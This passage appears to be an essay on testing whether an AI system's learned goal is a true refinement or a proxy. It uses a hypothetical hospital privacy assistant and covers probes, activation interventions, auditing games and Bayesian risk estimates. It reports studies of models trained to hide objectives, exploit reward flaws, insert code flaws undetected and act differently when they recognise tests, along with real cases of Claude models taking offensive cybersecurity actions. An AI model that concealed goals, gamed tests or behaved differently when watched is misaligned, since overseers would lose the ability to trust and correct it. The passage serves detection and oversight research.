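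Much of the movement may simply come from training itself, whatever the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of one model, each on a different trait. All the copies moved partly in a common direction, which accounted for about half the length of each movement. The cosine similarity between movements was positive for all 276 pairs of copies, even when the two traits led to opposite behaviour.

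A proxy could also develop without moving any trait that the tester thought to measure. There may be no persona vector for paying too much attention to diagnoses, and an assistant that does so needn't be more dishonest or power-seeking. In a related experiment, reported in *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false facts using two kinds of dataset. One came from instructing the model to assert the falsehood, and the other presented a coherent world in which it was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts.

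When the researchers passed both datasets through the original model and projected the activations onto eight persona vectors, the two datasets had similar profiles on every trait. Both looked more dishonest than matching datasets of true facts. The vectors could be used to detect the falsehoods, but not to tell which dataset would do more damage. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that such a detector measures only the traits that somebody chose in advance.

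A direction's meaning may also change between checkpoints, as it did during OLMo's pretraining. Fine-tuning is much shorter and may change directions less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Galichin and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses existing features rather than creating new ones. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which tested persona vectors for many traits, leaves open whether the relations between the vectors persist after fine-tuning.

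Trait measurements are more useful for checking whether further training changed the assistant's character. If the assistant became much more sycophantic at the same checkpoint where it began to withhold more records, it may be trying to avoid complaints, and a better understanding of privacy is a less likely explanation. If no measured trait changed, a broad change of character is less likely, but the assistant could still have learned either "prevent identification without consent" or "withhold serious diagnoses".

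### Controls for a measured shift

The most useful control is a comparison fine-tune. The hospital can train several copies of checkpoint 39 on equal amounts of different data, then measure them all with the same prompts. Two of the copies should learn from records on which the candidate goals disagree. The developers can label one copy's records by whether the patient is traceable and the other's by whether the diagnosis is serious. Suppose the results are as follows:

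| Further training from checkpoint 39 | Shift towards consideration |
|---|---|
| Complaints | 2.0 |
| Ordinary privacy records | 1.4 |
| Records labelled by traceability | 1.9 |
| Records labelled by seriousness | 1.8 |

Training on ordinary records produces most of the shift, so the complaints account for at most 0.6. Even that may be chance. If repeated runs on ordinary records gave shifts anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1, the result for complaints would be unremarkable. The last two rows matter more for the question of refinement. Training towards either candidate goal moves the assistant by almost the same amount, so the tester can't use this direction to determine which goal the assistant has. Shifts of 1.9 and 0.2 would have made the direction worth including as evidence.

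Random directions give a baseline for how large a shift could arise by chance. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. With 4,096 numbers in each activation, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a similarity of 0.11 would be about seven times the typical size.

But this baseline is easy to beat, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a stricter control in their steering experiments. They kept the same responses, randomly swapped the labels marking which ones expressed the trait, and built a vector from the result. Their real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as those of the swapped-label and random vectors. The tester can run the same control on a direction for consideration, and can also compare it with directions for unrelated traits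 such as formality.

Extracting the direction again at each checkpoint shows whether it has changed. In the two-number example, suppose the direction extracted from checkpoint 40 is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Although the two directions are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, the movement from (10, 0) to (12, −1.5) is zero along the old direction and 0.7 along the new one. The tester should therefore measure both checkpoints along both directions. If the assistant moved along one direction but not the other, the result is too sensitive to the choice of direction to use.

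Extracting a trait's direction from the later checkpoint may fail if the assistant now refuses to act out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that researchers can sometimes recover the direction by using a vector from a related version of the model, which for the hospital could be an earlier checkpoint. The tester would then need to steer the later checkpoint with that vector to check that it still represents the same trait.

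For that check, the tester adds the vector to each checkpoint and confirms that the assistant becomes more considerate and that a random vector of the same length has little effect. It is best to try several strengths, because a tester who tried only a high one might wrongly conclude that the direction had stopped working. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment rose at lower strengths and fell at higher ones, as the model's output degenerated.

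A tester can also check a direction by removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction from a model's activations reduced misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, while removing a random direction made no such difference. In a smaller model, though, steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. That result came from one run per condition, but it suggests that the tester should check a direction on the finished checkpoints, because steering away from it during training may have the opposite effect.

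## Probing for the goal and intervening on it

A tester can look in the assistant's activations for representations of traceability and seriousness, rather than consideration, which is too general a trait to distinguish the hospital's two candidate goals. The tester can then alter those representations and see whether the assistant's decision changes.

### Training a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

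$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer while the assistant processes a record, $w$ is the probe's list of weights and $b$ is a constant. To train a probe for traceability, the tester labels several hundred records as traceable or not, runs them through the assistant and saves $h$ for each. An algorithm then adjusts $w$ and $b$, leaving the assistant unchanged, until $p$ is close to 1 for the traceable records and close to 0 for the others.

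A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 500 records, so only its accuracy on new records counts. Suppose it sorts 95 per cent of new records correctly, when half of them are traceable. This shows that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of record, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the assistant uses that information. A language model's activations contain a lot of information about a record it has just read, and a probe might equally well recover whether the patient was admitted on a Tuesday. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

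### How a probe inherits the ambiguity of its data

Suppose the tester trains the traceability probe on the hospital's original training records. Every traceable record there was also serious, so the two features have identical labels.

Imagine that an activation has only two numbers. One is 1 for a traceable record and 0 otherwise, and the other is 3 for a serious diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The training records then produce either (1, 3) or (0, 0). With $b = -2$, the three probes in this table give the same answers on both kinds of training record, but they disagree on the others:

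| Weights | Traceable and serious | Neither | Traceable, minor | Untraceable, serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 88% | 12% | 88% | 12% |
| (0, 1.33) | 88% | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| (0.4, 1.2) | 88% | 12% | 17% | 83% |

Only the probe with weights (4, 0) reads traceability. But probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it would favour (0.4, 1.2), the smallest of the three. The tester would label this probe "traceable", find it always right on records like the original ones, and not realise that it mostly reads seriousness.

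The remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of records with each of the four combinations, so that the two features vary independently. The tester should also vary names, record length and the size of the patient's home town within each combination, or the probe may read one of those instead. The tester can use the same records to train a separate probe for seriousness. If the traceability probe gives serious and minor records about the same average reading, it is probably not reading the diagnosis.

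### Altering one representation at a time

The tester can now ask which of the two representations the decision depends on. Let $u_T$ and $u_S$ be the directions of the probes for traceability and seriousness, scaled to length 1, so that a probe's reading is $h \cdot u_T$ or $h \cdot u_S$. The directions may overlap, in which case moving the activations along one of them also changes the other reading. To lower the traceability reading by $c$ and keep the seriousness reading fixed, the tester adds

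$$\delta = -c\,\frac{u_T - (u_T \cdot u_S)\,u_S}{1 - (u_T \cdot u_S)^2}.$$

For example, let $u_T$ be (1, 0) and $u_S$ be (0.6, 0.8). Adding (−2, 0) would lower traceability by 2 but also lower seriousness by 1.2. The formula gives (−2, 1.5), which lowers traceability by 2 and leaves seriousness unchanged.

The experiment has six steps:

1. Choose records that are traceable and serious, such as the village record, and that the assistant withholds.
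2. Run each record normally and save both readings.
3. Run it again. At the chosen layer, lower the traceability reading to its average for untraceable records, keep seriousness fixed, and let the rest of the network finish its computation.
4. Note whether the assistant now releases the record.
5. Start again from the unaltered record, and this time lower seriousness while keeping traceability fixed.
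6. Repeat with random changes of the same size, to see how often any disturbance changes the decision.

There are four possible outcomes:

| After lowering traceability | After lowering seriousness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Withhold | The decision depends on traceability |
| Withhold | Release | The decision depends on seriousness |
| Release | Release | The assistant withholds only records that are both, or any disturbance leads to release |
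| Withhold | Withhold | Either feature is enough, neither matters, or the change missed the representation that the assistant uses |

If the assistant releases the record both times, the tester can check what it did after the random changes. If it released the record then too, the tester has probably just disrupted it. If the assistant withholds the record both times, the tester can lower both readings at once. A release would then suggest that either feature alone was enough for it to withhold the record.

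Real results will be less tidy, so it is better to measure the probability that the assistant withholds a record than to observe a single decision. If lowering traceability cut that probability from 97 to 30 per cent, but lowering seriousness cut it only to 90 per cent and random changes only to 93 per cent, the decision would depend mainly on traceability. The tester should also start from records that the assistant releases and raise each reading in turn.

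### Goals inside game-playing agents

Researchers have done the most detailed work of this kind on small networks that play games. The coin agent of Langosco and colleagues shows why a tester needs to know which part of a system produces its decisions. The team tested the agent's critic on 950 images and found that its estimates depended little on the coin. They also calculated which parts of an image most affected those estimates, and the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

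A tester who treated the critic's values as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the permeable wall instead of passing through it. Langosco and colleagues point out that, because the actor and the critic can differ in this way, an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the intended values perfectly.

Researchers have both located and altered a goal representation in the maze-running mouse. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Using three distances, such as the straight line from the fork to the cheese, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy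 whether the mouse would reach it. They concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected these and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. This showed only that the information was present, so to test whether the mouse used it, they replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the decision mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

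Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 activations. When they raised an activation in one of the 11 channels, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for places near its usual route to the corner. In small mazes without cheese, the typical probability of each step towards the chosen place was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese in the chosen place worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

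Some of their changes worked in only one direction. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it had no effect. A tester who only lowered the traceability reading, or only raised it, could therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant doesn't use it.

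For some systems, a tester can read the policy directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to cross a small grid with lava. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training, and the agent learned to solve the task. The tree showed that the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava, but had not learned to look for the goal. Marton predicted from this that the agent would fail in other layouts, and it got stuck when the goal and the lava moved. Retraining with varied positions fixed the problem.

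Getting stuck is arguably a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it. Still, the faulty rule was visible in the tree before any test in a new layout, because the tree was the policy itself. Marton also tried training a neural network and then converting it into a tree, but the converted trees often performed much worse than the networks, so reading one could mislead a tester about the original network. The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes on a set of standard control tasks, and nobody can write out a large language model so compactly.

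### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

To test how well auditing tools work on language models, researchers train models to have a secret and then ask investigators to discover it. In one such test, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found the objective.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe that exercise and replace the human teams with an AI investigator so they can repeat it many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded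 if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. It raised success to 58.0 per cent without examining the target's internals. Tools that read or altered activations were less effective. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confession, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

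Internal tools sometimes misled the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misbehaviour it didn't have, and the overall success rate with this tool was only 22.3 per cent. In other cases, internal tools gave the investigator an idea that had been missing. Conversation revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, raised this to 8, because features related to regulation prompted the investigator to ask about it. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025), raised it to 14. Two of the tools that used only prompts did slightly better, with 15.

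The hospital's tester has an easier task than this investigator because the tester already knows the two main candidate goals. Sheshadri and colleagues say that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. In one case, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator never worked out that the model was cheating on programming tests. On the other hand, the researchers implanted their models' behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a proxy that developed gradually.

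### Descriptions of activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

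The researchers checked some descriptions by intervening. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

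Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI investigators studying the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. These investigators found the root cause of the model's misalignment more often than those without NLAs, and could do so without seeing its training data. According to the website monkfrom.earth, they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent without NLAs. If those figures are right, NLAs help considerably, but investigators who use them still usually fail.

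For the village record, an NLA might produce a sentence such as "a neighbour could recognise this patient". This may not be the assistant's reason, because training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activation, and a false description can do that too. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the text a model has read, and that these don't become rarer with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually get the theme right and the details wrong.

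Two other papers tested the details in NLA descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed specific claims and checked whether the reconstruction changed accordingly. It found evidence that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of the claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions with rivals. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. Against fluent versions of itself that contained false claims, it won only 56 to 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An NLA may therefore be reliable about whether the assistant is processing a medical record from a village, but much less reliable about whether the village or the disease mattered.

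Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a test closer to the hospital's question. They showed the model Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A symbol marked the correct answer to each of the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the symbol and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the symbol had caused the mistake. The judge's results stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and a design change that helped with most other tasks didn't help with this one.

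Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tester therefore has to change the record or the activations to learn whether the decision depended on traceability.

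### Objections to looking for a goal

Critics may doubt that there is a goal to find. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar described examples of goal misgeneralization as sparse and open to interpretation, and thought that AI systems might not yet be goal-directed enough to show it clearly. The maze network also suggests that a goal may be spread over many parts of a network and vary with the situation.

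The intervention on the village record requires only that the network represents traceability and seriousness, and that the tester can alter one without the other. The network doesn't need to store a single goal. However, the result may not apply to other kinds of record. Just as the mouse's choice depended on how far away the cheese was, the assistant might respond to traceability in short records and to seriousness in long ones, so the tester should repeat the experiment on many kinds of record.

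Redundant pathways are a more serious difficulty. If the assistant represents traceability in several places and the tester alters only one, the others may keep the decision the same. The tester can estimate how much is missing by comparing the intervention with a change to the record itself, much as Mini and colleagues compared their changes with moving the cheese. Suppose moving the patient to a large city in the record lowers the probability of withholding by 90 percentage points, while altering the traceability reading lowers it by 20. Most of the effect must then pass through something the tester hasn't altered. Because redundant pathways can hide an effect in this way, a changed decision is much better evidence than an unchanged one.

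The assistant's concepts may also differ from ours, and Friedl and colleagues note that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs at all. The assistant might not represent traceability, only how small a place is or how unusual a record looks. A probe trained on village records could detect one of these instead and still be accurate. The tester should try the probe on cases where these properties don't coincide, such as traceable patients from cities and untraceable ones from villages.

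If the probe fails on those cases, its mistakes give some idea of which concept it has found. NLAs can also help, since they sometimes reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. A mismatch is not necessarily a problem, because the assistant's concept might include ways of identifying people that the hospital had overlooked, such as matching a record with a public fitness log. Whether that concept refines the developers' value depends on whether they would accept those cases once they understood them. Some concepts may not translate well into our words, though, and I don't know of a reliable way for a tester to recognise when this has happened.

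### How far internal evidence escapes the limits of behaviour

The impossibility results apply to behavioural evidence. Friedl and colleagues, for instance, state theirs for training strategies that depend only on what an agent does. A tester who examines the internals of two assistants may therefore be able to distinguish them even if they make identical decisions.

The tester can also alter activations while the assistant processes a real record in its ordinary queue, so the record contains no sign of a test. The assistant might still recognise the test from the alteration, because models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have added to their activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention. If the tester suspects that the assistant protects privacy only when it recognises a test, they can try to alter its representation of being tested and see whether its decisions change.

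But finding that representation raises the same problem as finding traceability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that when an NLA describes a state as the belief that a test is under way, the state could instead encode an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format. The tester would need realistic tests and odd-looking real records to separate these possibilities.

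An intervention is still an experiment on behaviour, but the tester changes the network instead of the record. If two goals lead to the same decision after every change the tester tries, the tester still cannot tell them apart. Altered activations may also be unlike any that the network produces by itself, so its response to them could be a poor guide to how it normally works. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the maze network behaved coherently at all under some of their changes.

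Marton's decision tree largely avoids these problems, because anyone who has read the whole tree can predict what the agent will do in any layout. For a language model, the tester has only probes for a few concepts and the results of a few interventions. If the assistant released the village record when the tester lowered traceability, and withheld it when the tester lowered seriousness, "withhold serious diagnoses" could hardly be its whole goal. It could still be trying to avoid blame, since it would expect less blame for releasing a record that nobody could trace. Testing that would require a probe for whether anyone would discover a leak, trained on records in which discovery and traceability vary independently.

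## Combining the evidence into a verdict

The hospital's tester can use Bayes' rule to combine test results, the training history and findings from inside the network. The tester first gives each candidate goal a probability. After each result, the tester multiplies each goal's probability by how likely the result would be if the assistant had that goal, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. All the hospital's probabilities, results and costs here are invented.

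Suppose the tester starts with three candidates:

- The identification goal, "prevent identification without consent", has a probability of 0.45.
- The diagnosis goal, "withhold serious diagnoses", also has 0.45.
- The test-dependent goal, "prevent identification during tests, and otherwise withhold serious diagnoses", has 0.10.

### Twenty held-out records

The tester gives the assistant 20 records that describe serious illnesses but that nobody could trace to a patient. The identification goal calls for releasing all of them and the diagnosis goal for withholding all of them. The assistant releases 17.

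Assistants make mistakes, so suppose it would release each record with probability 0.9 if it had the identification goal and 0.2 if it had the diagnosis goal. (If the tester used 1 and 0 instead, this mixed result would be impossible under either goal.) Each release then multiplies the odds of the identification goal over the diagnosis goal by 4.5, and each refusal divides them by 8:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^{17}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^{3} \approx 250{,}000{,}000.$$

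We shouldn't believe a ratio of 250 million to one. The calculation treats the records as independent, but the tester may have written all 20 by making small changes to four originals. If the assistant released one version because of a quirk in the wording, it probably released the others for the same reason. Each record multiplied the odds by about 2.63 on average, so if the records are so alike that they count as only four, the ratio is $2.63^4$, or about 48.

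It doesn't take much similarity to cause this. A standard estimate of the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. With 20 cases, a correlation of 0.21 is enough to reduce them to four. With the same correlation, even thousands of cases would be worth fewer than five, so the tester would learn more from a few records of a different kind.

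### A goal that passes every test

With the ratio of 48, the probabilities change as follows:

| Candidate goal | At the start | After the 20 records | After an internal finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Diagnosis | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Test-dependent | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The test-dependent goal and the identification goal both became more likely because the diagnosis goal became less likely. An assistant that recognised the test would behave the same way with either of the first two goals, so the odds between them stay at 4.5 to 1. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that no further test of this kind can make the test-dependent goal less likely relative to the identification goal.

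An internal finding can help separate the identification goal from the test-dependent one. Suppose the tester suppresses the assistant's representation of being tested, and its decisions stay the same. If this result is four times as likely under the identification goal as under the test-dependent one, the probability of the test-dependent goal falls to about 0.05. The result doesn't help separate the identification goal from the diagnosis goal, because neither depends on whether the assistant is being tested.

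The starting probabilities still affect the final ones. A tester who started with 0.30 for the test-dependent goal and 0.35 for each of the others would finish with 0.17 for the test-dependent goal.

### Where a factor of four could come from

The factor of four has to come from trials of the method on models whose goals are known, because the goal of the hospital's assistant is unknown. The hospital could train 20 copies to prevent identification all the time and another 20 to do so only in tests, then apply the intervention to all of them. If decisions stayed the same in 16 of the consistent copies and 4 of the test-dependent ones, the ratio would be 0.8 to 0.2, or four. By the same counts, if the assistant's decisions had changed, the probability of the test-dependent goal would have risen to 0.47.

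Forty models give only a rough estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.6 to 10, so the probability of the test-dependent goal could be anywhere from 0.12 down to 0.02.

Real trials have been smaller. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes one in which a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Five models are too few to show that the method never misses. A more cautious estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. The estimated chance of a clean result is then 3/4 for a benign model and 1/5 for a malign one, so a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is benign by only 3.75.

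The three malign models were also easier to catch because they weren't trained to conceal what they were doing. In the most recent exercise, Anthropic's audit missed a model that inserted flaws into code only after it had used the same memory file in several contexts.

Trials need harmless models too. In another exercise, reviewers found highly concerning behaviour in all four misaligned models, but also some concerning behaviour in all four comparison models. Concerning behaviour would therefore not have been evidence of misalignment unless it was severe. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built all had hidden behaviours, so their success rates don't show how often a harmless model would be flagged, which is also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

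Sheshadri and colleagues' results also varied with how they had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the AI investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Even if it never flagged a harmless model, finding nothing would multiply the odds that a model was harmless by only about 2 for the easiest group and 1.3 for the hardest. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

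*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical models with planted biases. An auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When the agent used only the models' outputs, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the models mentioned their bias in their reasoning. If the hospital's trial models talked openly about diagnoses, the tester would overestimate how well the method works on an assistant that doesn't.

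### How published assessments combine evidence

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a method close to the hospital's calculation, applying Bayes' rule to infer a language model's objective as a reward function. On a task about toxic language, uncertainty about the objective of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters shrank over five rounds. But as happened with the 20 records, a tester can become much more certain overall without separating two goals that predict the same results.

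Anthropic's assessment has the same structure but states its overall conclusion in words. It starts from a "moderately strong" prior belief that the company's training would not produce a model with coherent misaligned goals, then adds evidence from monitoring the training, auditing the model and watching its early use by staff. Anthropic considers three explanations for finding no sign of hidden goals: the model has none, it concealed them, or nothing in the assessment brought them out. Anthropic thinks concealment is unlikely because the model seemed too poor at keeping secrets, and it treats real use as evidence against the last explanation. It concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

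Anthropic gives real use more weight than internal evidence and treats it as the main safeguard against evaluation awareness, because real use involves no test for the model to recognise. Its researchers also suppressed the model's representations of being tested, which modestly increased some misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic counts this as only some evidence, because it hasn't shown directly that the method would reveal misalignment of this kind.

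The hospital can check whether this ranking is sound. Suppose the tester adds ten independent records to the assistant's ordinary queue, and the assistant releases nine. An assistant with the test-dependent goal would release a record with probability 0.9 if it recognised the test and 0.2 if it didn't. If it recognised half the records, the result would favour the identification goal by about 19 to 1, much more than the internal finding did. If it recognised 95 per cent of them, the result would favour that goal by only about 1.06 to 1. Real use therefore deserves more weight, provided that the assistant can't tell when the tester is watching. Anthropic also notes that real use may be less varied than tests, and few records in the hospital's queue will help distinguish the candidate goals.

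In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues are more sceptical of putting numbers on evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They reviewed the case that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned goals. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They didn't publish likelihood ratios, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

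They used five grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The stealth tests gave moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Similarly, the hospital's 20 records support a claim about tests better than a claim about ordinary work. Barrett and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes decision to deploy a system. The two reviewers who graded the evidence found the process valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

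I still think writing down numbers is useful, because it helps us see which assumptions matter. Counting the 20 records as four cut the first ratio by a factor of about five million but lowered the final probability of the identification goal by less than 0.02. Changing the starting probability of the test-dependent goal made a much larger difference. A tester who knows this will spend less time writing similar records and more time on the training history and the trials.

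Little of the literature so far covers internal evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists more than 20 core references for evidence from behavioural tests and six for evidence from mechanistic explanations of behaviour. The hospital should also have someone else check its estimates. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy.

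### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 0.93 doesn't tell the hospital what to do. Suppose it can either accept the assistant's new decisions without review or suppress them by retraining the assistant. Let $p$ be the probability of a real refinement, $C_S$ the cost of suppressing one, and $C_A$ the cost of accepting a proxy. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_A$, and suppressing has an expected cost of $pC_S$. Accepting is therefore better when

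$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_S}.$$

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be one half. But an assistant with a proxy goal might release traceable records of embarrassing complaints, and the hospital couldn't take them back. Suppressing a refinement mostly means more work for staff and slower research. If accepting a proxy is 20 times as bad as suppressing a refinement, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95, and the hospital should not yet accept the new decisions.

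It has a third choice, which is to keep the assistant's new decisions but have the privacy officer review every release. Suppose the reviews cost 0.3 and reduce the harm from a proxy from 20 to 4. The expected costs are then:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept without review | 0.07 × 20 = 1.42 |
| Suppress | 0.93 × 1 = 0.93 |
| Keep, with review of releases | 0.3 + 0.07 × 4 = 0.58 |

(The products use unrounded probabilities.) Review is the best choice here. The assistant can keep withholding records like the village one without review, because the hospital can release them later if withholding them was a mistake.

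With these costs, accepting without review is the best of the three choices only when $p$ is above about 0.98. A second, independent internal finding of the same strength would raise $p$ to about 0.97, so review would still be better. More findings of this kind would never quite be enough, because they don't make the diagnosis goal less likely relative to the identification goal. The tester would also need a few more held-out records, different from the first 20. Repeating the same intervention would not count as independent evidence, and neither would a clean record under review if the assistant treats review as a test. In that case, the reviews might be the only thing preventing leaks, and the hospital would find this out only after ending them.

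The tester should also doubt the calculation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes a probability within an argument from the probability someone assigns to the argument. The 0.93 is part of an argument that covers only three goals, and "avoid blame" isn't one of them. If the tester thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant has some unlisted goal that would have produced the same results, $p$ falls to 0.88. The paper leaves open how much evidence is adequate, and the formula above can be used to decide this only by people who can agree on the costs.

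### What should reopen the verdict

The clearest reason to reopen the verdict is a decision in ordinary work that is unlikely under the identification goal. Suppose the assistant releases a traceable record of a minor complaint when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. With the same error rates as before, the probability of that release is 0.1 under the identification goal and 0.8 under either rival. A single release would lower $p$ from 0.93 to 0.62.

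The tester should first find out whether a mistaken belief explains the release. Anthropic ran a similar check after Claude models took part in real cybersecurity incidents. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. When researchers altered the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions, so the stated belief was not a sufficient excuse. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout.

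A change in the assistant or its work should also prompt a review of the verdict. Retraining can alter its goal, and a new tool can put it in situations that the tests didn't cover. The model that Anthropic's audit missed would have caused no harm in the company's ordinary use at the time, but it could have caused harm if that use had changed.

The hospital should recalculate if it learns that its methods are worse than it thought. If later trials showed that the intervention misses half of test-dependent models instead of a fifth, the factor of four would fall to 1.6, and the probability of the test-dependent goal would return to 0.12. New informed answers from the developers could matter even more, because they could change which decisions count as correct.

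Developers revise such verdicts. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also revised a rating for chemical and biological risks after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.
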